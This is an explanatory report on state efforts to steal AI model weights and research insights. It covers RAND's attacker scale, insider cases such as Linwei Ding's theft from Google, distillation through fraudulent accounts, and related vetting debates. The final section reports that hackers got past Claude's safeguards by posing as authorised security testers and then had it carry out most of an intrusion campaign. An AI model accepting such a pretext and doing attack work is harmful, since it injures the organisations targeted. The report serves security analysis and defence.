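Outsiders most easily overlook a state's advantage in preparation. An intelligence service may have access to a telephone company or an equipment supplier years before it hears of a particular AI developer. RAND cites press reports that American agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of "implants", both physical and digital. A service with such access can use it against a new target far sooner than a criminal gang could build the same access from nothing.

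An officer who breaks into a foreign company on government orders doesn't normally fear arrest at home, while a criminal does unless his government shelters him. Governments can also use the law to collect hacking tools. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, pointed to Chinese rules that oblige organisations with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which he said passes them to its hackers. The rules' stated purpose is to manage security risks, and Beijing denies that it hacks foreign companies.

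RAND mostly assumes in its scores that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer's own government is much harder to defend against if it is willing to use its powers at home. This applies as much to a laboratory in Beijing worried about Chinese agencies as to one in San Francisco worried about American ones, though the two have access to quite different courts.

A state can learn from intercepted communications without entering the developer's systems. A wiretap on two engineers can capture an algorithmic insight directly. It won't yield model weights, though it may show who has access to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat visual and audio surveillance as a high-priority threat to insights and as a supporting technique in the theft of weights.

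A state can also put hackers, recruiters and burglars under one command. If the target machine has no outside connection, the hackers' colleagues can try to reach it through someone who enters the room or the firm that services the cooling. Criminals bribe people and break into buildings too, but RAND describes OC3 as a team of information security professionals, while its definition of OC4 adds people trained in human intelligence and physical operations. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and a mixed team is best placed to find such a gap.

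A state attacker can also be more patient. Nevo's main example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. He and the American government attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, though Russia denies it. The attackers got into SolarWinds, a company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks, and tested their malicious code on its servers for months before targeting any customer. They then hid a backdoor, a concealed way in, inside an ordinary software update that about 18,000 organisations installed.

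The attackers used the backdoor against only about 200 of those 18,000 organisations. Their code lay dormant for roughly two weeks before contacting them, and a human operator controlled each intrusion. 80,000 Hours estimates that they had about 14 months of undetected access. A criminal group with access to that many networks would probably have tried to make money from as many as it could before someone noticed. The Russian service, if it was responsible, could leave almost all of them alone because it didn't need the operation to pay for itself.

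### What one more attack costs

A worked example shows how much a state can save by reusing its tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence service spends $5 million developing a way into a widely used operating system and then uses it in 50 operations. Each operation's share of the development cost is

$5,000,000 ÷ 50 = $100,000.

A gang that needed the same capability for a single job would have to pay the full $5 million, five times the maximum OC3 budget. Criminals also spread their costs by using one tool against many victims, but they have to recover the money from those victims.

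The $100,000 is an average. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation once the tool exists, may be only a few weeks of staff time plus the expected loss from exposing the tool, since the vendor will then fix the flaw. If the chance of exposure is *q* for each use and a replacement costs *R*, that loss is about *q* × *R*. With a replacement cost of $5 million and a 2 percent chance of exposure, it is again $100,000. Against a developer whose monitoring raises the chance to 20 percent, it is $1 million. Good monitoring can therefore deter a state even if it doesn't block the first attack, since the service may prefer to save the tool for a target with weaker monitoring.

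Fifty uses is a reasonable assumption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study in which an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its disclosure by somebody else. A state that runs 100 operations a year could reach fifty uses in six months. However, zero-day lifespans vary widely, and a state can't know in advance which of its tools will last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give market prices of between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the platform, so a $5 million capability might combine several flaws.

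### What repeated attempts add

RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and a state can keep trying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attempt on a developer has a 5 percent chance of success and that a state makes 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of another, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one success is

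1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A defence that stops 95 percent of attempts would thus let a persistent attacker in more often than not.

Real attempts are not independent, because they may share a cause of success or failure. If all 20 rely on the same software flaw, and there is a 5 percent chance that the developer's systems have it, then either every attempt works or none does, and the overall probability remains 5 percent. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If one of a building's 20 doors is unlocked, a burglar who picks a door at random has a 5 percent chance of getting in, but one who never tries the same door twice is certain to get in by the twentieth try. A 5 percent chance per attempt can therefore mean an overall chance of anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

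Defenders also learn, and a clumsy third attempt may lead them to fix the weakness that the twentieth would have used. An analyst who uses the 64 percent figure should therefore explain how she thinks the attempts are related. Her estimate should be lower for twenty copies of the same deceptive email to one office than for a mixture of emails, approaches to staff and attacks on suppliers. A state's range of professions also helps here, because it makes the attempts less likely to fail together.

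Layered defence relies on the same arithmetic. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer (another invented figure), he would get through two layers one time in four and eight layers one time in 256. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, an intelligence service can get past them all by recruiting him.

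### Weaknesses in the scale

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same class, OC3, although they pose different problems. A disgruntled researcher already has access but may know nothing about hacking, while a foreign gang can hack but has no access. RAND's justification is that defending robustly against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap, and that its SL3 benchmark includes the measures for both. This is reasonable for someone drawing up a security budget but less helpful to an investigator, who can't tell from "OC3" whether to look for an employee or a ten-person gang abroad.

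The grouping also affects the scores, because RAND scored each vector according to whichever member of a class was best at it. The OC3 scores therefore describe a composite attacker with an insider's access and a gang's technical skill, which may not exist unless a gang recruits an insider. This makes the finding about the eight vectors more convincing, because a vector qualified only if neither a gang nor an insider had much chance of using it successfully.

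A single scale also hides differences between states. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in money, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, and that it combined all of these into one ranking in which every class has the capacities of the classes below. A hypothetical small state with excellent human sources but only two competent hackers might belong in OC4 for recruitment and OC2 for hacking. A developer that chose OC3 as a compromise would protect itself too little against the state's recruitment and too much against its hacking. RAND replies that companies and policymakers need some set of steps for matching protection to risk, and that readers should choose the class that fits best and then adjust for the differences. Making those adjustments requires knowledge of particular intelligence services, which most developers lack.

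The scores rest on expert opinion, which RAND's method could have influenced. After an initial round, RAND showed the experts tentative scores and asked them to suggest changes, encouraging them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and an expert who suggested no change may have agreed with the score or lacked time to review it. The final figures are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages.

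RAND justifies relying on experts by pointing to gaps in the public record. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't show that their answers are right. RAND could overrule a claim that an attack was infeasible by citing a case in which someone had done it, but it had no equivalent way to overrule a claim that an attack was feasible, since a lack of public cases proves little. It could therefore catch underestimates of attackers more easily than overestimates.

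Some of the people involved in the study have a commercial interest in the subject. On its page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the AI security company Irregular names its chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author. Such a company may gain if developers take state attackers more seriously. The experts from AI companies had mixed incentives, because SL4 and SL5 would slow their own work, and the experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. These interests are a reason to want people outside this group to check the scores, though they don't make the scores wrong.

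Later work has not supplied that check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts of their own and identified 44 vectors for the theft of insights, but 38 of these came from the earlier study, and the two studies share two authors. Thiergart and colleagues adopted the OC5 definition unchanged. They thank, among others, OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, which shows that people responsible for real systems find the vocabulary useful, but not that RAND's experts were right about an OC4 operation's chances of success.

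The scores are also dated. RAND said in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, which could bring some of the eight vectors within a criminal's reach. To test the scores properly, researchers would need a record of attempts by each class of attacker, including the failures, but intelligence services don't publish records of their own attempts.

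## How do states reach AI developers through people?

An intelligence service that wants a developer's secrets can recruit someone who already has access to them. Its officers first look for people with the right access, then work out what each candidate wants or fears. Trainers traditionally teach four motives under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other pressure) and ego. An officer then builds a relationship with the candidate, often under a false name, before asking for anything secret. The candidate becomes a source by agreeing to help, although some sources never learn which country they are helping. The officer then sets the source tasks, pays them, arranges safe communication and checks that the material is genuine.

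The American prosecution of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, shows most of these steps. The approach began with a harmless request, and each later one went only slightly further. According to prosecutors, a university in Nanjing invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in 2017. Xu met him there under a false name, posing as a representative of a science association, and the engineer received $3,500 and his travel costs. Early the next year, Xu asked for technical specifications, then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and proposed a meeting in Europe. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The Chinese government called the accusation a fabrication.

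Partners of the United States also recruit in Silicon Valley. In 2022 a San Francisco jury found that Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, had acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia. A Saudi official had given him a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Abouammo said he had only been doing his job, and has appealed as far as the Supreme Court.

An employee who steals on his own initiative takes the secrets first and looks for a buyer or patron afterwards. Nobody has taught him to avoid detection, so he may make obvious mistakes. But counterintelligence staff also have no messages or payments from a foreign intelligence officer that might alert them before the theft.

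### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google began with a job search. Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that lets thousands of AI chips operate as one supercomputer. The Wire China, a magazine that followed his trial, reports that in August 2020 he started talking to a commercial recruiter in China. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. Then, in May 2022, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, spoke to him.

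Ding began uploading material from Google's internal documents to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. He first copied the material into the notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to government figures reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets. The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates them and a custom network card. They did not include model weights, so a recipient would still have had to build a supercomputer and train a model on it.

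The indictment and the trial testimony show how little Google knew at each stage.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files | Its systems logged transfers, but it did not discover these |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become Rongshu's chief technology officer | Nothing of the offer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Nothing of his role there |
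| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to the start-up programme MiraclePlus | Nothing of the company |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Detected the upload |
| 8 December 2023 | Denied planning to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted the files | Closed the case |
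| 26 December 2023 | Resigned, with a one-way ticket to Beijing already booked | Only that he was leaving |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the pitch, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

Google had a system for flagging staff who appeared to be in two places at once. Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge at the office, and the colleague did so on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. The investigator who interviewed Ding by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning in China, testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

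Investigators reasonably suspected that Ding might be changing jobs and hoping to poach colleagues, because some of the 66 files he uploaded in December contained information about Google employees. They asked him about this, accepted his denial, and did not discover the previous year's uploads until a tip about his Beijing pitch prompted a search. Those earlier uploads might have gone undiscovered if he had not spoken publicly.

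A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years. The sentence still exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

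By October, the Justice Department had appealed the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding had appealed his remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Did the Chinese state direct Ding?

Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that it does not require that government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so the jury could convict Ding without finding that he had acted for China's government. After the verdict, an FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* nevertheless said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on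 behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described the theft in much the same way.

In August the judge found the evidence too weak even for that lower standard. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. By late 2023 Ding had only formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

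The uploads that prosecutors charged as theft ended in spring 2023, but Ding courted state bodies that autumn, and this gap decided the matter. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan, and he listed a state supercomputing company as a prospective customer. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the schemes that offer money and facilities to researchers who bring expertise from abroad. Prosecutors argued that he could have planned this from the start, but Chhabria would not infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September.

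Ding also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after he had begun seeking those customers. Chhabria said prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft, so it could not support the espionage counts. An intelligence analyst can still consider it. The download makes it more plausible that Ding planned to use the files in business with state customers, but it does not suggest that any of them sent him to get the files.

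Other evidence points away from a state operation. Prosecutors offered no proof that Ding forwarded the files to anyone. They alleged that he invented a reference from a Google vice president and downloaded voice-changing software the day before MiraclePlus was due to call that reference. Ding also advertised his Google expertise on a Beijing stage while he still worked at the company, which an intelligence officer would hardly have let a source do. The record shows no handler, and this is stronger evidence because the FBI had seized Ding's devices and the court saw many of his private messages. Prosecutors sometimes keep intelligence out of court to protect its origin, but the public evidence fits an ambitious thief much better than a recruited agent.

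The US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities on 19 October 2026. The law it used covers foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, whether or not a state is involved, so the sanctions are not new evidence of state direction. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors say Ding signed over a 7 percent stake in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be true if the money never arrived.

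A government can benefit from a theft it did not order. Ding's slides for investors cited Chinese policies that encourage computing infrastructure, and the talent programme offered a possible reward. China defends such programmes as ordinary competition for skilled people, and many of them are. An employer looking only for spies may therefore overlook an engineer who steals on his own initiative, hoping to profit from a government's published priorities.

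### North Korean workers with borrowed names

According to the US Justice Department, North Korea has its technology workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies using stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home, so that a worker in China or Russia appears to log in from an American address. Most of the wages go to the North Korean government, which denies wrongdoing. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that this work earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

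Christina Chapman of Arizona ran such a "laptop farm" for workers who obtained jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Ordinary hiring checks may not catch an impostor. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired one after four video interviews and a background check on the real American whose identity he was using. The company noticed only when his new computer began loading malware.

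Most of these workers seem to want wages, unlike spies sent to steal a particular model, but once hired they have an employee's access. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a case in which someone overseas had used a laptop farm to take export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A frontier developer is probably more exposed through a contractor who writes routine software than through its research staff, whom colleagues tend to know from universities and conferences. Meeting new staff in person and checking where their laptops are would stop much of this, with little intrusion on anyone's privacy.

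### The Manhattan Project comparison

People who worry about theft from AI developers often point to Soviet espionage against the American atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, also passed on information about it. Both men had volunteered their help, and Soviet officers then ran them as sources through couriers. An employee who starts alone, as Ding did, can therefore become a state's agent later. In 1950 Moscow denied any connection with Fuchs, but retired Soviet officers later published accounts of working with him.

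The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. It still had to find uranium and build reactors.

Similarly, a thief who steals a training method needs advanced chips to use it. Stolen model weights have no real atomic counterpart, because a thief with enough chips can use them at once. A training method may also be obsolete or widely known within a year or two, whereas a bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949. The atomic bomb came from one secret government programme, while AI developers publish some of their research and hire each other's staff.

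The motives also seem different. Fuchs and Hall were drawn to communism, whereas Ding wanted money and a company of his own. However, Hall later said that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. An AI researcher who feared that one country or company would monopolise very powerful AI might reason the same way, and no check for debts or foreign payments would reveal that motive.

### Limiting what each person knows

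General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to restrict each worker to what he needed to know for his job. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer won the scientists more freedom to discuss one another's problems, because he thought they would solve them faster. The laboratory built its bombs in little over two years, but the Soviet spies Fuchs and Hall could learn a great deal there.

Experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of algorithmic insights, which RAND published in July 2026, rated human routes to those insights as highly feasible. These routes include accidental disclosure by employees, for instance in a conference talk, as well as spying. The main remedy the study proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that fewer people and devices hold a complete idea.

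A calculation with invented figures shows the benefit. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Among 50 people it is about 5 percent, but those 50 still need the secret for their work. When Ding took files from Google, the company had already restricted them to staff whose jobs involved the subject, and he was one of those staff.

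The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formally classified information, separated networks and an insider-threat detection programme, which a company could probably manage without changing much about how it works. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in isolated, shielded facilities after government-standard vetting, some of which may require government help. They might also face limits on remote work, travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that this would disrupt research more than guarding weights does, because weights can stay on a few protected servers while ideas are spread among people and documents. They do not say which ideas justify such restrictions. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and most of its insights at level 2.

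ISL5 would be hard to justify for an idea that competitors will probably discover within months. It makes more sense for a few methods that give a long lead or make dangerous capabilities easier to build, if the developer can identify them before everyone in the company has discussed them.

### Vetting without discrimination

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and other threats it linked to China. The initiative came to include many cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding rather than stealing secrets. Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, was acquitted of every charge, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records. MIT Technology Review found in late 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the defendants it had identified were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted,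 although some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

Suspicion also harms research. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. AI developers could still lose many researchers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had in the United States.

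Suspicion of a scientist can help a rival state. In 1950, American officials stripped Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist trained in the United States, of his clearance on suspicion of communism. They later deported him, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. During Ding's trip in 2023, an employee compared their hardships with Qian's.

Supporters of stricter screening reply that the China Initiative's failures were mostly in proving crimes by academics, and are weak evidence about theft from companies. Courts have upheld convictions in corporate cases, including that of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer convicted of conspiracy to commit economic espionage (Second Circuit, 2024). Supporters also argue that governments vet people for access to far less valuable secrets, and that an intelligence service can threaten relatives who live within its reach. An employer that ignores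 foreign ties may leave its staff exposed to that pressure.

These are good reasons to vet people who hold the most valuable secrets, but not to rely on nationality in doing so. The first company sanctioned under the trade-secrets law later used against Zhisuan was a Russian broker of hacking tools. American authorities say it bought zero-day exploits from Peter Williams, an Australian former manager at a US defence contractor, according to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. A screen for people from rival states would not have flagged him. Ding had become a permanent resident in 2021, so the American export rules that can require a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology would not have applied to him in the same way.

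Even a fairly accurate screen for spies would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of them spies, and its screen flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 250 innocent people. Supporters can fairly argue that 254 reviews do little harm compared with losing years of research, provided the reviews really are confidential and don't quietly block anyone's promotion. If the screen gives heavy weight to Chinese birth, most of the innocent people it flags will be Chinese-born.

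Checking Ding's conduct would have given Google better clues than his birthplace did. The company could have searched a year of his transfers once it found one suspicious upload, asked for proof of where he was, and looked for outside companies in his name. Applying such checks to everyone with sensitive access is fairer, but it means watching more people. Staff who want to report safety problems may fear that the monitoring will expose them. A developer can limit that harm by monitoring its own systems rather than private accounts, and by protecting the records of those who raise concerns. It also needs a way for employees whose families are under threat to ask for help without losing their jobs.

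## How do states take AI technology remotely?

An intelligence service can take an AI developer's technology from abroad without having anyone inside the company. News reports often conflate three activities: breaking into a developer's systems, distilling its models through ordinary customer access, and using AI to break into someone else's systems. Only the first two take something from the developer, although the third shows what attackers can now do.

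On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state hackers, and The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool against government agencies. Neither newspaper reported that China had hacked the AI companies, though anyone who saw both headlines could easily conclude that it had.

| Activity | What the attacker gains | Who has documented it | What remains unproven |
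|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a developer | Weights, code, research notes | Security firms, for technology companies in general | Any state theft of a frontier developer's weights |
| Distillation | Answers to train another model on | The developers, then US agencies | How much it helped, and what part Beijing played |
| Intrusion elsewhere, with AI as the tool | Whatever the victim holds | AI companies, security firms, US agencies | In several cases, who did it |

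### Break-ins at AI developers

By early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier developer's weights. In the best-known break-in at a developer, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details of staff discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not take weights, but such discussions can contain algorithmic insights. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and told its employees about the breach but not the public. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, more than a year later, after someone talked to a journalist.

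CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to hackers linked to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The figure includes only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and could link to a state, so it depends on who buys the company's products and which states' hackers it recognises. It doesn't measure the total number of intrusions. It also covers technology companies in general, most of which don't develop AI. On AI specifically, CrowdStrike offers only a judgement that AI capabilities are likely to be high-value targets.

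The growth figures have a similar problem. CrowdStrike said that state-linked intrusions into cloud systems rose by 266 percent in 2025. Without the earlier number, readers can't tell whether cases rose from ten to 37 or from 1,000 to 3,660. CrowdStrike sells cloud security, so it has an interest in reporting large increases, though it would also lose customers if its warnings regularly proved false.

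CrowdStrike's findings about indirect routes may matter more to an AI developer. Criminal access brokers, who specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access, advertised 277 technology companies, nearly 30 percent more than a year earlier, and an intelligence service can buy from them. Hackers linked to North Korea, which denies such activity, compromised a software package that programmers download about 100 million times a week, and even a developer with excellent defences may install such a package.

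Anthropic has since disputed the Financial Times report, saying that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). RAND did not respond to requests for comment. If Anthropic is right, the security rating in the newspaper's report is only an outsider's estimate.

### Distillation through customer accounts

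Distillation is much better documented. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A busy programmer might reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account in a month, so each account could look ordinary until somebody compared it with the others. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which gets most of the press attention.

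In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opens by calling the culprits "China-backed", but eWeek quotes the memo as describing foreign entities "principally based in China". A company can be based in China without acting for the government, so the Axios wording is a much stronger claim.

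On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Z.AI had allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models step-by-step reasoning. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

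The advisory adds companies, models and dates to Anthropic's account but is probably not fully independent of it. Only the companies that run the models have complete records of the queries sent to them and who sent them, so the agencies must have relied on those records unless they had intelligence from inside the Chinese firms. The American companies also compete with the firms they accuse. Still, several American developers have made similar complaints, and a government agency that publicly names six companies risks embarrassment if one of them can prove it wrong.

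The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek used extracted data to help train its R1 reasoning model and V3, the model underneath it. DeepSeek has given a different account of R1. When its paper on the model went through peer review at *Nature* in 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. Outsiders can't determine which account is correct without DeepSeek's training data.

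The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so the agencies were correcting a popular misreading as much as a claim by the company.

### Did Beijing know?

The agencies judged that the distillation had happened "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", in Help Net Security's paraphrase. "Likely" leaves considerable room for doubt, and a government can know about an activity without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) blames China, but the article itself names six companies and describes the government as probably aware of what they were doing.

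It is easy to believe that Chinese officials knew of the extraction. Beijing supervises its large AI companies closely and makes them register chatbots before offering them to the public, and senior leaders have met DeepSeek's founder. OpenAI had also publicly accused DeepSeek by January 2025, so for most of the period officials could have learned of the allegation from a newspaper. For the same reason, the judgement that they knew is weak evidence about state policy. An order to share the extracted data among rival companies, or state money for the accounts, would be much stronger evidence that the state directed the extraction. The public summaries of the advisory mention neither.

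China rejected the accusations as groundless and called distillation a common practice in the industry. American developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the advisory itself accepts that the technique is legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Critics add that the American companies trained on other people's books and articles without asking. But the accusation is about using false identities and evading the seller's limits, and a defence of distillation in general doesn't answer it.

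Some of the suspicious traffic may have an innocent explanation. The advisory describes a grey market of resellers ("transfer stations") through which Chinese companies reach models that American developers do not sell in China. Ordinary Chinese programmers have the same reason to use resellers. Hundreds of unconnected people might share one reseller's accounts, and the American provider would see those accounts active day and night and hitting their limits. To show distillation, the provider also has to examine the prompts, for example to see whether thousands of accounts send slight variations of the same reasoning problem.

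The U.S. government's response so far may not change much. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan announced in April would frighten China's laboratories.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

A model trained by distillation learns how the original answers the kinds of questions the distiller asked, but learns little about subjects the distiller didn't ask about. The distiller doesn't get the original's weights, design or training code, and needs a capable model to start from.

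The 16 million exchanges alone are too little data to build a frontier model. If each contained 2,000 tokens (an average invented for this rough calculation), the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage of training V3, more than 400 times as many.

Small amounts of data can be valuable late in training, when a model that already knows a great deal learns to reason, write code or use tools. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, were enough to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are a modest but useful amount, and the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax are a large one.

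Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including those no customer has discovered. He can run the model out of the developer's sight and retrain it to drop its refusals. He may also get an unreleased model, whereas a distiller has to wait for the release and keep coming back as better models appear, which gives the provider repeated chances to detect him or feed him worse answers. Stolen weights are therefore more valuable, but distillation is cheaper and less risky, and so far only distillation has left a large public record.

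How much the Chinese companies gained is unknown. Just Security noted this uncertainty about the campaigns disclosed in February, although it favours government action against them. Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted answers, and comparing the two. Only the accused companies could do this, and they have no reason to publish the results.

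### Break-ins elsewhere that use AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude Code programming tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Anthropic said that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in at a handful of decision points. The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to test security on the targets' behalf.

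The report drew criticism because outsiders could check little of it. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign, but no independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the group and which organisations had been targeted. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help other defenders look for the same intruders.

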